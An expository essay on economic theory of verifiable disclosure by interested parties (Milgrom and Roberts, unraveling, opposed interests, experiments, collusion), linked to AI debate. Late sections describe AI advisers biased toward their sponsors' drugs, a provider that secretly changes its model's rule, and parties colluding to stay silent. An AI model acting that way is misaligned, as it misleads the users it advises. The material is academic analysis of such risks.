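# Milgrom and Roberts on relying on interested parties, and the parallel with AI debate

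## What one informed party reveals when its claims can be checked

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, an economic theory paper by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, studies a decision maker who has to learn the facts from interested parties, meaning people who hold relevant information and care which decision she takes. For example, a buyer hears about a product from its seller, a regulator gets cost figures from the firm whose prices it sets, and a court hears evidence from the two sides of a lawsuit. Milgrom and Roberts examine the conventional wisdom that competition between such parties brings out everything relevant, at least when the decision maker can verify what they tell her. They find that competition is sometimes unnecessary and sometimes not enough. The paper appeared as a discussion paper of the Cowles Foundation at Yale in May 1985 and in the *RAND Journal of Economics*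 in spring 1986.

Milgrom and Roberts's paper is also relevant to AI debate. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems compete to convince a human judge. Their proposal also depends on whether a less informed listener can learn the truth from speakers who want to win.

The case with only one party comes first, because it shows how much a decision maker can get without any competition.

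### The persuasion game

The model goes back to Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, who used the name "persuasion game" for a situation in which interested parties give a decision maker information in order to influence her decision. With one party and a finite number of possibilities it runs like this:

1. There is a state, *x*, which stands for whatever matters to the decision: the quality of a product, say. The decision maker knows how likely each possible state is, but not which one is true.
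2. The party knows *x*.
3. The party makes a report, *S*. A report is a set of states, and it has to contain the true one.
4. The decision maker sees *S*, draws a conclusion about *x*, and decides.

In verifiable disclosure, a party can withhold information or be vague but cannot state a falsehood undetected. Its report must be true, but it can be as precise as "the quality is exactly 4" or as vague as "the quality is one of the possible qualities", which amounts to silence. Milgrom suggests that product demonstrations or truth-in-advertising laws might enforce this truthfulness.

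This result depends mostly on the buyer being able to check the seller's claims. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), studied the opposite case, in which the speaker can say anything without penalty and nobody can check it. A seller who always wants to sell more would then make whatever claim sold the most, regardless of quality, and a sensible buyer would learn nothing from it.

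In Milgrom's sales example, the buyer chooses a quantity *q* at a price *p* per unit. Her payoff is *xF*(*q*) − *pq*, where *F* rises with *q* at a falling rate, so each further unit is worth less to her than the one before. The seller earns a commission that rises with *q*. If the buyer expects quality *m*, she buys up to the point where *mF*′(*q*) = *p*. Since *F*′ falls as *q* grows, a higher *m* means a bigger purchase. The seller therefore wants her estimate *m* to be as high as possible, while she wants it to be right. The full-information decision is the quantity she would buy if she knew the true quality *x*.

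### Five qualities

Suppose the quality is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, all equally likely, and for now the seller can only prove the exact quality or stay silent.

A buyer who reads nothing into silence values a silent seller's product at the average, 3. Sellers of quality 4 and 5 would be undervalued, so they disclose. The buyer can then work out that a silent seller has quality 1, 2 or 3, and she lowers her estimate to 2. Now the seller of quality 3 would be undervalued and discloses too. That leaves only qualities 1 and 2, so her estimate falls to 1.5 and the seller of quality 2 discloses. The buyer then knows that a seller who is still silent has quality 1.

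Economists call this chain of reasoning unraveling. The buyer and the seller can each work through the steps beforehand, so the seller discloses at once. But the buyer has to follow the reasoning to the end. If she stops at the beginning and keeps valuing silence at 3, the sellers of 1 and 2 stay silent and she overpays for both.

Vague reports don't help the seller either. Suppose he may also claim that the quality is "at least 3". Taken at face value, this claim is worth 4, the average of 3, 4 and 5. The seller of 5 would rather prove 5, which lowers the claim's value to 3.5. The seller of 4 would then rather prove 4, which leaves the claim worth 3. Milgrom similarly remarks that a buyer who hears that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard might infer that it doesn't exceed it by much.

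### Why the argument works in general

The buyer can reach the end of the chain directly with a skeptical strategy. She assumes that any report *S* hides the facts least favorable to the seller, and acts as if the worst state in *S* were the true one.

Suppose a seller's quality is *x*. Every report he can make includes *x*, so the worst quality it allows is *x* or lower, and a skeptical buyer never estimates his quality above *x*. He can get an estimate of exactly *x* by proving that his quality is *x* or that it is at least *x*. Any report that is best for him therefore leads her to the full-information decision. His quality is then the worst that his report allows, as she suspected, so she has no reason to become less suspicious.

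This establishes that full disclosure is a possible outcome. Another is that the buyer ignores everything the seller tells her and he tells her nothing useful. This is a Nash equilibrium, because neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Milgrom considers it unnatural, since the buyer would have to ignore even precise proof of something she cares about. He rules it out by using a stricter concept, sequential equilibrium, which David Kreps and Robert Wilson had introduced. It requires the buyer to draw some conclusion consistent with any report she might receive and then act on that conclusion in her own interest.

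With that in place, Milgrom proves that the seller discloses everything relevant in every equilibrium. The proof is short. A seller of quality *x* can always prove *x* and get an estimate of *x*, so in equilibrium he never gets less than that. In symbols, if *r*(*x*) is the report he actually makes and *m*(*r*(*x*)) is the buyer's estimate after it,

*m*(*r*(*x*)) ≥ *x* for every *x*.

But a buyer who understands the seller's strategy is right on average, so her estimates, weighted by how often she forms them, must average to the true average quality. If every estimate is at least as high as the truth and the averages are equal, then no estimate can be higher than the truth. With the five qualities, the true values and the estimates both add up to 15, so she can't overestimate even one seller's quality.

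The buyer's skepticism therefore follows from the model, without assuming that she is suspicious by nature. If she read "at least 3" as anything better than 3, the seller of 3 would make that claim and gain from it, which the averaging argument has just ruled out.

Milgrom notes that his argument is essentially the one in a 1980 working paper by Sanford Grossman, with a slightly different notion of equilibrium. Grossman published the work in 1981 as *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and later theorists usually credit the idea to both of them.

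The result also holds outside the sales example. Wu (2022) proves in *A Role for Cheap Talk in Disclosure* that full disclosure is the only equilibrium outcome when the party can prove any true statement, the party always wants to push the decision in the same direction, and the decision maker has diminishing marginal utility. Earlier work, beginning with Daniel Seidmann and Eyal Winter in 1997, covers parties whose favorite decision depends on the state, but requires stronger conditions.

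### What the decision maker has to know

Milgrom and Roberts find that competition may be unnecessary if the decision maker is strategically sophisticated and well informed about both the relevant variables and the party's preferences. Although the point of the exercise was that she lacks information, the skeptical strategy requires quite a lot of it.

The buyer needs to know what the party wants, because otherwise she can't tell which facts are unfavorable to it. Suppose that in the example with five qualities, the seller is replaced by a consultant who has tested the product and can publish the result or stay silent. He wants the buyer's estimate to be high if the maker is paying him and low if a rival is, and the buyer thinks the two equally likely. If she values silence at 3, the maker's consultant publishes a 4 or a 5 and the rival's consultant publishes a 1 or a 2. Silence then comes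 from the maker's consultant with low results and from the rival's consultant with high ones. These still average 3, so the buyer has no reason to change her estimate, and the unraveling stops at its first step. When the maker is the client, she therefore values a product of quality 1 at 3.

A skeptical buyer needs to know what the seller could disclose. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a furnace salesman with a chart on which one model has a lower lifetime cost than some of its competitors. The chart may be accurate. The buyer assumes that the competitors missing from it are cheaper to run, but she can do this only if she knows they exist.

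The buyer also needs to know that the seller has the information. A seller's silence may mean that tests went badly, but it may also mean that he never ran any, in which case it is no evidence about the product. Milgrom acknowledged in 1981 that his model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which he called an extreme form of verification. He suggested but did not pursue a more realistic version, in which the number of facts the seller holds is random and the buyer can't check it.

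Some later models reach the same result with weaker assumptions. In *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé 2026), the party gathers its information in secret and has a limited ability to misreport it. The decision maker is still "maximally skeptical" in equilibrium and still learns everything the party has discovered, but not facts the party never looked for.

The party has to be able to prove what it knows, and the decision maker has to know that it can. Wu gives an example of evidence that is genuine but too coarse. A firm is hiring for its finance and accounting departments. Half of the applicants are unskilled, a quarter are financial analysts and a quarter are accountants. Every applicant likes finance best, then accounting, then rejection. The firm gains 1 from putting a skilled worker in the right department and loses 2 from any other hire. The analysts and accountants all hold the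 same degree, which proves that they are skilled but not which skill they have.

In the best equilibrium available, analysts show the degree and ask for finance. Half of the accountants do the same, and the other half show the degree and ask for accounting. A request for finance therefore comes from an analyst with probability 2/3, and the firm expects 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2 = 0 from granting it, so it flips a coin between hiring and rejecting. It turns away half of the analysts and puts a quarter of the accountants in the wrong department. This happens even though nobody lies about the degree and the firm is as suspicious as it should be, because both kinds of applicant hold identical evidence. If the degree named the skill, the firm could learn which skill each applicant has.

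Finally, the decision maker has to be able to take in what the party shows her. Milgrom worked out a variant in which the seller holds *N* pieces of data and the buyer can absorb only *k* of them. He assumes that the pieces are independent given the quality, and that a higher reading is always better news about quality. In one equilibrium, the seller shows the *k* most favorable pieces, and the buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst one she saw. Her estimate of quality is correct on average. But if she can absorb only three of ten test scores, two products with the same top three look identical to her even if one of them failed the other seven tests, so she can no longer count on reaching the full-information decision.

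How much this matters depends on the setting. A purchasing manager who buys furnaces every month probably knows which figures a salesman should have and what it means when one is missing. A juror hearing about an industrial process for the first time probably doesn't, and she can't hold an omission against a company if she doesn't know there was anything to omit. The company's opponent in court may well know, and has a strong reason to bring up the missing fact if it hurts the company.

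## How competition between informed parties can replace skepticism

In a lawsuit, the company's opponent brings up a fact the company left out because the juror's mistake would hurt the opponent. Milgrom and Roberts's main result on several parties relies on the same incentive. A naive decision maker takes disclosed facts at face value and infers nothing from what the parties left out. She can still reach the full-information decision if the parties have opposed interests, meaning that for any wrong decision, some informed party prefers the full-information decision.

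### The theorem and its proof

Several parties now know the state *x*. Each makes a true report, which may be vague, at the same time as the others. Write *d*∗(*x*) for the full-information decision in state *x*. The condition is that

for every state *x* and every decision *d* other than *d*∗(*x*), at least one party that can prove *x* strictly prefers *d*∗(*x*) to *d*.

If this holds, no wrong decision survives in equilibrium. The proof looks for a party that would gain by changing its report:

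1. Suppose that in some equilibrium the reports lead to a wrong decision *d* in state *x*.
2. By the condition, some party prefers *d*∗(*x*) to *d* and can prove *x*.
3. Let that party prove *x* while the others report as before. Their reports are true, so none of them contradicts the proof. The decision maker now knows the state and takes *d*∗(*x*).
4. The party has gained by changing its own report alone, so the original reports were not an equilibrium.

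If at least two parties can prove *x*, there is an equilibrium in which the right decision is made. When everyone who can prove *x* does so, no single party can change the decision by saying less.

The proof requires only that the decision maker take *d*∗(*x*) once somebody has proved *x*. It requires more of the parties, and it also assumes that they don't randomize. If they did, the decision might sometimes be too high and sometimes too low, and the condition would also have to cover gambles over decisions.

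Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, summarize the result in terms of information. If in each state some party wants that state known, full revelation is the only equilibrium. With a naive decision maker, the result is slightly weaker when stated in terms of decisions, because she sometimes makes the right decision without learning the state.

### Two parties and five numbers

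Suppose again that the state is a number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and that the right decision equals that number. Each party can prove the number or stay silent. A naive decision maker who hears nothing picks the average, 3.

In the first case, one party wants the decision to be as high as possible and the other wants it as low as possible. If both stay silent, she picks 3. When the number is 5, that guess is too low, so the party that wants a high decision proves the number is 5. When the number is 2, the guess is too high, so the party that wants a low decision proves it is 2. When the number is 3, her guess is already right and neither party gains by speaking. Any wrong guess is either too high or too low, so one party always wants to correct it.

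Vague reports don't change this. If the number is 3 and one party claims it is "at least 3", she would pick 4, so the other party proves it is exactly 3.

Now suppose both parties want a high decision. If the number is 1 or 2, both prefer the decision maker's guess of 3 to the truth, so they keep quiet. Adding more parties with the same aim wouldn't change this. A skeptical decision maker does better because she takes silence to mean the number is 1. The parties then prove any higher number, just as a single seller would.

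| True number | Opposed parties, naive decision maker | Both want high, naive decision maker | Both want high, skeptical decision maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

So in this example, either opposed interests or skepticism is enough. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that in other settings the decision maker needs both competition and skepticism.

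### What the decision maker no longer needs

A decision maker does not need strategic sophistication when the informed parties have opposed interests. She never has to ask why one party is silent, because the party that would lose from her mistake speaks up.

The decision maker also doesn't need to know in advance which issues are relevant. A buyer who faces one furnace salesman has to know which competitors are missing from his chart. If the maker of a cheaper furnace is also present, that maker will show her the figures, even if she has never heard of the product.

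She also doesn't need to know what each party wants. In the earlier example, a consultant might be working for a product's maker or for a rival. Suppose now that each side hires a consultant, both consultants have the test result, and the buyer can't tell who works for whom. The rival's consultant will publish the result if she is about to overvalue the product, and the maker's consultant will if she is about to undervalue it.

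Milgrom and Roberts summarize their result by saying that competition can reduce the decision maker's need for strategic sophistication and for prior knowledge of the relevant variables. She also does not need to know the parties' preferences, because the proof above does not use that knowledge.

However, she may reach the right decision without having good reason to trust it. If both consultants secretly work for the maker, a naive buyer overpays and has no way of noticing. Someone, not necessarily the decision maker, has to make sure that the interests really are opposed. In a lawsuit, the rules of procedure largely ensure this by giving each side its own lawyer.

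### A decision maker who wants what is best for the parties

Milgrom and Roberts write that competition can also replace skepticism when the decision maker is trying to advance the parties' own welfare. An arbitrator might be in this position, or a manager dividing a budget between departments.

Suppose the decision maker ranks decisions by the sum of the parties' payoffs, and *d*∗(*x*) is the single best decision by that measure. Any other decision must then leave at least one party worse off than *d*∗(*x*) would, because otherwise its sum would be at least as high and *d*∗(*x*) would not be the single best. If the party made worse off can prove *x*, it will. The same argument works for any other welfare measure that never falls when no party loses.

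For example, a council has to decide whether to build a road past two farms, and both farmers know how it would affect them both. If one farmer would gain 5 from the road and the other would lose 3, the council should build it, and the first farmer will prove the figures if the council is about to refuse. If the second farmer would lose 8 instead, the council should refuse, and that farmer will prove the figures if the council is about to build. The farmers don't have to disagree for this to work. If both would gain from the road, either of them will prove the figures if the council is about to refuse.

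But this argument covers only the people who are there to speak. If the road also floods a third farm whose owner knows nothing of the plan, the other two owners may both be happy not to mention it. The argument also doesn't cover an ordinary buyer who is trying to advance her own welfare, because a mistake that harms only her may suit every seller.

### Why opposition matters more than numbers

The proof needs one party with the right motive and the right evidence. Adding parties helps only if it makes such a party more likely to be present.

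Miura (2012), in *Strategic Communication Games*, finds this pattern in a model of elections. Media outlets observe the policies that two candidates propose, and each outlet either reports them to the voter or withholds them. If the only outlet's preferences are far enough from the voter's, she may choose the wrong candidate in every equilibrium. The candidates also have a reason to please the outlet, which shifts policy in its favor. This distortion can persist when there are several outlets with the same bias, but it disappears when outlets are biased in opposite directions, and the outcome is again the policy that the median voter prefers.

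Rivalry for customers is not enough either. Gentzkow and Kamenica give an example with two drug companies. Each drug works well for a given patient with probability 0.2. Half of the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work well for them. Before anyone knows the results, each company decides whether to let patients find out how well its own drug works for them. The shares of all patients who buy from each company are:

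| | Second company conceals | Second company reveals |
|---|---|---|
| First company conceals | 25% and 25% | 40% and 20% |
| First company reveals | 20% and 40% | 34% and 34% |

If only one company discloses, four in five of the patients who always buy learn that its drug doesn't work well for them and buy the other one. The company loses more sales this way than it gains from the more cautious half. Whatever its rival does, each company sells more by concealing, so neither discloses anything, even though both would sell more if both did. If they colluded to maximize joint sales, patients would learn everything.

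If each company could also reveal the facts about its competitor's drug, however, each would want to do so, and full disclosure would be an equilibrium. Unlike the parties in a persuasion game, these companies choose a disclosure policy before they know the facts. But the example still shows why the theorem requires that the party with a motive to correct an error can also prove the truth.

Competition between firms may not protect naive consumers. In *Cursed Consumers and the Effectiveness of Consumer Protection Policies*, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021) show in a theoretical model that two competing firms exploit consumers who are too trusting about undisclosed quality if the firms differ in quality, few consumers are this trusting, and average quality is high.

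### What people do in the laboratory

Economists have tested how skeptical people are using a game much like the five-number example. One participant, the interested party, sees a number from 1 to 5 and either reveals it or stays silent. Another, the decision maker, guesses the number. She earns more the closer her guess is, and the interested party earns more the higher she guesses.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, used this design with a single party and found that decision makers were not skeptical enough about silence. Benndorf, Kübler and Normann report that unraveling is generally incomplete across such experiments, and that participants with the worst information are not the only ones who conceal it.

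Sheth (2019), in *Disclosure of information under competition*, took over the design and compared one party with two. The experiment had 173 participants at the University of Nottingham, who played 30 rounds without feedback. In the version with two parties, each had his own number. The decision maker guessed both numbers and named the party she preferred. The computer then picked one party to be paid, choosing the preferred one with a probability of 75%, so each had a reason to win her over. The parties revealed their numbers this often:

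| Number | One party | Two parties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7% | 8.7% |
| 2 | 24.6% | 41.3% |
| 3 | 71.4% | 85.0% |
| 4 | 91.1% | 97.7% |
| 5 | 97.1% | 98.2% |

With one party, withheld numbers averaged 1.85, but decision makers guessed 2.29 on average. A party holding a 2 could therefore expect to do slightly better by staying silent, and about three quarters did. With two parties, withheld numbers averaged 1.62, while the average guess barely changed, at 2.23. Competition hadn't made decision makers more skeptical, and they overestimated the withheld numbers by more than before.

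They still earned more with two parties, mainly because they saw more numbers outright. They could also avoid silent parties, and when only one revealed his number, they nearly always preferred him. When Sheth removed this advantage by averaging the earnings over both parties, the remaining gain was only marginally significant (p = 0.054).

Penczynski, Koch and Zhang (2025), in *Disclosure of Verifiable Information under Competition*, found no such benefit. Their sellers chose which evidence about a product to show buyers, who then bid for the product. In an earlier account of the project, in *Strategic Behavior in Markets and Teams*, Zhang (2018) reports that buyers bid less than the average of the evidence they saw, so they allowed for some selection, but not enough. Competition led sellers to disclose more but also made buyers more naive, which offset the gain. Describing the situation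 as competitive instead of monopolistic was enough to change how buyers behaved. Penczynski and colleagues suggest that buyers feel safer under competition and so become less skeptical.

The two results may differ because they involve different kinds of disclosure. In Sheth's game, a revealed number leaves nothing to infer, so a naive decision maker can use it as well as anyone. A buyer who sees a few favorable pieces of evidence still has to consider what she wasn't shown, so she loses more when she becomes less suspicious. Skepticism also seems to vary with the setting. Koch, Penczynski and Zhang (2025), in *Adaptive Skepticism in the Face of Uncertainty*, suggest that buyers may be naive less often when features of a real market prompt them to look closely.

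Neither experiment on competition tests the opposed-interests theorem directly. In Sheth's experiment, both parties wanted high guesses, and neither could prove the other's number. In the other experiment, the sellers were competing for a sale.

In *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets*, Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari (2024) gave two equally informed parties opposite aims but allowed them to lie. They recruited 192 students for 30 rounds each. Both parties saw the same number between −100 and 100, and the decision maker had to guess whether it was positive or negative. One party always earned more if she guessed positive, the other if she guessed negative. Either party could misreport the number at a cost that rose with the size of the lie.

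Adding a second party barely improved decisions and roughly doubled the total amount spent on misreporting. Decision makers guessed wrong 27.8% of the time when one party reported and 26.0% of the time when both did. They almost always followed the reports when both had the same sign, but split almost evenly between the two answers when the first party reported a positive number and the second a negative one. If either party could have proved the number, that would have settled the dispute. In theory, decision makers could have done better even without proof, since lying was expensive and, with one party or two, there is an equilibrium in which the decision maker is always right.

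## What happens when the conditions fail

The theorem on opposed interests assumes that a party with a motive to correct a mistake can prove the whole truth, that nobody can lie, that the parties already know the facts, and that each acts alone. Economists have since relaxed all these assumptions, and the theorem depends on some much more than on others.

### Less than full proof

In the theorem's proof, one party corrects a mistake by proving the state exactly. In *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, Lipman and Seppi (1995) study parties who speak in turn and can prove less than this. Lipman and Seppi look for rules of inference that lead a decision maker to the truth even if she knows very little about the parties' preferences or strategies. They find that if she knows the parties' preferences conflict, the parties need to be able to prove surprisingly little.

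The game with five numbers shows how this can work. Suppose one party wants a high decision and the other a low one, but the decision maker doesn't know which party wants which. Neither party can prove which number is correct, but each can prove that any wrong number is wrong. The first party names a number, and the second either accepts it or disproves it and names another. The decision maker believes the first party unless the second disproves its number, in which case she believes the second.

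Suppose the number is 4 and the first party wants a high decision. If it names 5, the second party disproves 5 and names 1, so the decision maker picks 1. If it names 4, the second party can't disprove 4, so the decision maker picks 4. The first party therefore tells the truth. If the first party instead wants a low decision and names 2, the second party disproves 2 and names 5, so the first party again does best by naming 4.

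The decision maker gets the right answer although nobody can prove it and she doesn't know what each party wants. But if both parties wanted a high decision, the first would name 5 and the second would accept it. Weak evidence is enough here only because the parties disagree. Each party's preference must also stay the same whatever the number is. Lipman and Seppi (1992), in *Partial Provability in Communication Games*, likewise consider parties whose payoffs depend on the decision but not directly on their private information, and give lobbying and trials as examples.

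### Costly lies

In the game that Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari tested, the parties could lie at a cost. That game has an equilibrium in which the decision maker is always right, but Vaccari (2021), in *Competition in Costly Talk*, gives a reason to doubt that people would ever reach such an equilibrium.

In his model, two parties know how much better option A is than option B, expressed as a number that is negative if B is better. The decision maker wants the better option. Unless the number is extreme, one party wants A and the other wants B. Each reports a number, and a false report carries a larger penalty the further it is from the truth.

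Suppose A's supporter would claim at most 10 to get A chosen if the two options were equally good. Then there is an equilibrium in which he claims 10 whenever the true number is between 0 and 10, and otherwise tells the truth. B's supporter always tells the truth. The decision maker picks A only if A's supporter claims at least 10. She always picks the better option, because when the number is negative, claiming 10 would hurt him more than getting A chosen would help him.

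Now suppose the number is 4 and both parties report 4. For the equilibrium to hold, the decision maker has to pick B, even though both parties have told her that A is better. She would have to believe that both had departed from their usual strategies, and that B's supporter had paid to tell a lie that could only hurt him. It would be more natural to assume that only one party had departed, if that is enough to explain the reports. She would then conclude that the number is 4 and pick A. But then A's supporter has no reason to pay for exaggerating, so the equilibrium does not hold.

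Vaccari proves that every equilibrium in which the decision maker is always right fails this test, which Kyle Bagwell and Garey Ramey proposed in 1991. These equilibria also fail a second test, which allows for a tiny chance that she misreads a report.

In the equilibrium that survives, the parties mix truth and exaggeration unpredictably. If A's supporter always told the truth, B's supporter would lie just enough to win. A's supporter would then exaggerate to stop him, and the lies would grow until winning was no longer worth the lie it required and B's supporter went back to the truth. A's supporter could then stop exaggerating too, which would give B's supporter a reason to lie again. When one option is much better, a lie big enough to win isn't worth telling, so both parties tell the truth. When the options are close, the decision maker sometimes picks the wrong one. If the two parties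 are evenly matched, she does best to follow the more extreme of two conflicting reports.

The result depends on the kind of decision she has to make. In *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, Emons and Fluet (2009) also let opposed parties lie at a cost, but their arbiter can choose any number, as a court does when it sets damages. As Vaccari describes their result, the parties exaggerate in opposite directions, the arbiter infers the truth from their reports, and this equilibrium is robust. He points out that his own decision maker has only two options.

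### Silence that may mean ignorance

The theorem also assumes that whoever would lose from a mistake knows enough to correct it. Suppose instead that a court must decide whether a firm or its customer is in the right, and that each is equally likely to be. The firm has an 80% chance of finding proof of the truth, and the customer has a 20% chance. Each shows its proof only if the proof helps its own case.

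The court sees no proof 20% of the time when the firm is right and 80% of the time when the customer is right. So when both sides are silent, there is an 80% chance that the customer is right, and the court should rule for the customer. It then makes a mistake only when the firm is right but has found no proof, which is 10% of all cases.

By comparison, a neutral investigator who finds proof half the time (the average of the two parties' chances) and otherwise guesses is wrong in 25% of cases. A court that hears the parties but flips a coin when both are silent is wrong just as often. Hearing the parties is better only if, when both are silent, the court rules against the one that should have been able to produce proof.

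Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, finds the same advantage in a fuller model. Even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the two parties, hearing their cases is strictly better than having the arbitrator investigate, because the arbitrator can decide which side bears the burden of proof. In an earlier version of the paper, Shin (1996) traces this to increasing returns, meaning that each improvement in a party's information is worth more than the one before. In the example, if the firm found proof 90% of the time and the customer 10%, the average would be the same but the court would be wrong in only 5% of cases.

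So the court has to be skeptical even when the parties' interests are opposed. It has to know which party was more likely to have evidence and hold that party's silence against it. A naive court would do no better than the investigator.

Other models are less favorable to the adversarial procedure. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, compare a court that sees only each side's most favorable evidence with a neutral one that averages a whole sample. They find that neither court is always better when evidence is costly.

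In *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) consider parties who may know nothing and whose evidence, if they have any, is independent given the state. If disclosure is free, each party reveals exactly what it would have revealed alone. An opponent adds its own evidence but doesn't lead the first party to reveal more.

Kartik and colleagues show that when disclosure is costly, a decision maker can end up worse off with two opposed parties than with one. Suppose a litigant has mildly favorable evidence that isn't worth the lawyers' fees. If he stays silent, he expects the court to think worse of his case than it deserves. But if he has an opponent, he expects the opponent's evidence to move the court toward the truth on average, which would raise its opinion of his case. Silence therefore hurts him less when he has an opponent, so he withholds more. Kartik and colleagues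 note that this weakens Shin's case for adversarial procedures.

The effect reverses if concealment is what costs money. For example, US regulators fined Honda $70 million in January 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. When parties face penalties like this, each reveals more if the other is present, and the decision maker always gains from hearing both.

### Evidence the parties have to gather

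In many disputes, nobody knows the facts until someone pays for a study. Gentzkow and Kamenica extend the analysis to parties who choose what to investigate before anyone knows the results, and who can't keep those results private. They identify the exact conditions under which competition never leaves people knowing less than collusion would. Those conditions failed in the case of the two drug companies, where competition did leave people knowing less.

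They call the condition "Blackwell-connected", after the statistician David Blackwell. It means that whatever the other parties reveal, each party can add, on its own, any further information that all of them together could have produced. If the condition holds, colluding parties never reveal more than competing ones. The proof resembles Milgrom and Roberts's. If colluding parties would reveal more, at least one of them must prefer that outcome and could bring it about alone, so the competitive outcome wasn't an equilibrium.

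The condition is hard to meet. Suppose one food company uses genetically modified ingredients and another doesn't. Doubts about safety cost the first company a lot of sales and bring the second a few. If either could settle the question alone, the first company would. But if each can do only a limited amount of research, the first does as much as it can and the second does none. If the two formed a cartel, both would do as much research as they could, because the first company gains more from it than the second loses.

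Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that research is free. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017) drop this assumption in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*. In their model, experts pay for evidence that they can then reveal or hide, and each expert spends less when another is added.

Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and an expert wants the decision maker to believe it. The decision maker thinks the expert had a 50% chance of finding proof either way, and she knows he would hide proof that the claim is false. If he shows her nothing, she puts the probability that the claim is true at 1/3. If the claim is true and he finds proof, showing it to her raises that probability from 1/3 to 1, a gain of 2/3.

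An opposed expert would have the same chance of finding proof but would reveal it only if the claim is false. If both experts were silent, the decision maker would put the probability that the claim is true at 1/2, because the opponent's silence is evidence for the claim. Proof would then raise her belief by only 1/2, so the first expert would have less reason to look for it.

The decision-maker may therefore prefer to hear from one biased expert even when an opposed one is available. This result depends on the experts' payoffs changing in proportion to her belief, and on her not paying them for their work. In 1999, Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole studied the case where she can pay them according to the decision she reaches. According to Gentzkow and Kamenica's summary, two opposed advocates then serve her better than one unbiased investigator, because they either gather more information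 or cost her less.

### Interests that are only partly opposed

Each party may agree with the decision maker on most things but have its own bias. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, study this case with AI models as the parties. They imagine a doctor who consults several medical models. Each model favors effective treatments, but also drugs made by its sponsor.

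With two drugs and two models, the payoffs might look like this:

| Patient | Drug prescribed | Doctor | Model 1 (favors A) | Model 2 (favors B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does better on A | A | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Does better on A | B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Does better on B | A | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Does better on B | B | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

In every row, model 1's payoff is higher if the doctor prescribes A, and model 2's is higher if the doctor prescribes B, so neither is a good adviser. But the average of their payoffs is exactly the doctor's in every row. The doctor's payoffs therefore lie in the convex hull of the two models' payoffs, which is the set of all their weighted averages with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. If both models' payoffs were higher for A in every row, every weighted average would be too, and the doctor's payoffs would lie outside the hull.

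Collina and colleagues only need this to hold approximately. Write *u*(*a*, *y*) for the user's payoff from action *a* in state *y*, and *U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) for the payoff of model *i*. They assume that there are weights *w*ᵢ and a constant *c* such that

|Σ *w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ *ε* for every *a* and *y*.

If *ε* is zero, Milgrom and Roberts's condition of opposed interests also holds, because a wrong drug lowers the weighted average and so leaves at least one model worse off. The same reasoning applied to the arbitrator who wanted what was best for the parties.

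The two models constrain the parties differently. In Milgrom and Roberts's model, the parties choose their reports after they learn the facts, and those reports have to be true. In the model of Collina and colleagues, an AI can say anything, but its provider has to commit in advance to a rule for how it will converse, which they compare to fixing a model's weights and deploying it. The user knows each AI's rule, so she knows how its answers depend on the facts and can correct for its bias. The guarantee doesn't cover a provider that can secretly change the rule once it sees her case.

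Suppose the AIs all have the same information, and a perfectly aligned one could teach the user which action is best. Let *V*∗ be her expected payoff from talking to that aligned AI, and *V* her expected payoff in some equilibrium among the misaligned ones. Then *V* is at least *V*∗ − 2*ε*:

1. If any one provider switched to the aligned AI's rule, the user could ignore the others and get at least *V*∗. She would take the same action whichever provider switched.
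2. In equilibrium, no provider gains by switching. The weighted average of their payoffs is therefore no higher after a switch than before.
3. Apart from the constant, that average is always within *ε* of the user's own payoff. So *V*∗ − *ε* ≤ *V* + *ε*.

If payoffs run from 0 to 1 and *ε* is 0.02, the user loses at most 0.04 by having no aligned AI to consult. In another version, she tests all the AIs and then uses only the one that serves her best, which gives her a similar guarantee even if an aligned AI couldn't have taught her the best action.

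Whether real users lie near the convex hull is an empirical question. Collina and colleagues had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios under a prompt that stood in for a person's values. The model then judged them under up to 100 rephrasings of that prompt, which stood in for imperfectly aligned AIs. The best weighted average of the rephrasings' judgments came much closer to the original judgments than any single rephrasing did. This is a fairly easy test, since rephrasings probably err in different directions and averaging cancels such errors. The same pattern appeared when they compared how people and language models answered opinion surveys, which is stronger evidence. But if every available AI shares a bias, no weighted average will remove it.

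### Collusion

These equilibria require only that no party can gain by changing its behavior alone. If the parties can make deals, the one that would correct a mistake may do better by accepting payment to stay silent.

Suppose one party would gain 5 from a wrong decision and another would lose 2, and the second party can prove the truth. Without a deal, it would do so. But if the first party pays it 3 to keep quiet, the first comes out 2 ahead and the second 1 ahead. The decision maker then gets it wrong, even though the parties' interests are as opposed as the theorem requires. Parties who meet in many cases may not even need money, because they can take turns, each staying silent when the other has more at stake.

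A deal like this works only if the mistake increases the parties' combined payoff. If one party's gain exactly equals the other's loss, no payment can leave both better off. The doctor is safe for a similar reason, because the two models' payoffs always add up to twice hers, so prescribing the wrong drug lowers their total. This protection depends on her payoff giving the two models' payoffs equal weight. If it were nine-tenths model 1's and one-tenth model 2's, a mistake that slightly hurt model 1 could benefit model 2 enough for it to buy model 1's silence.

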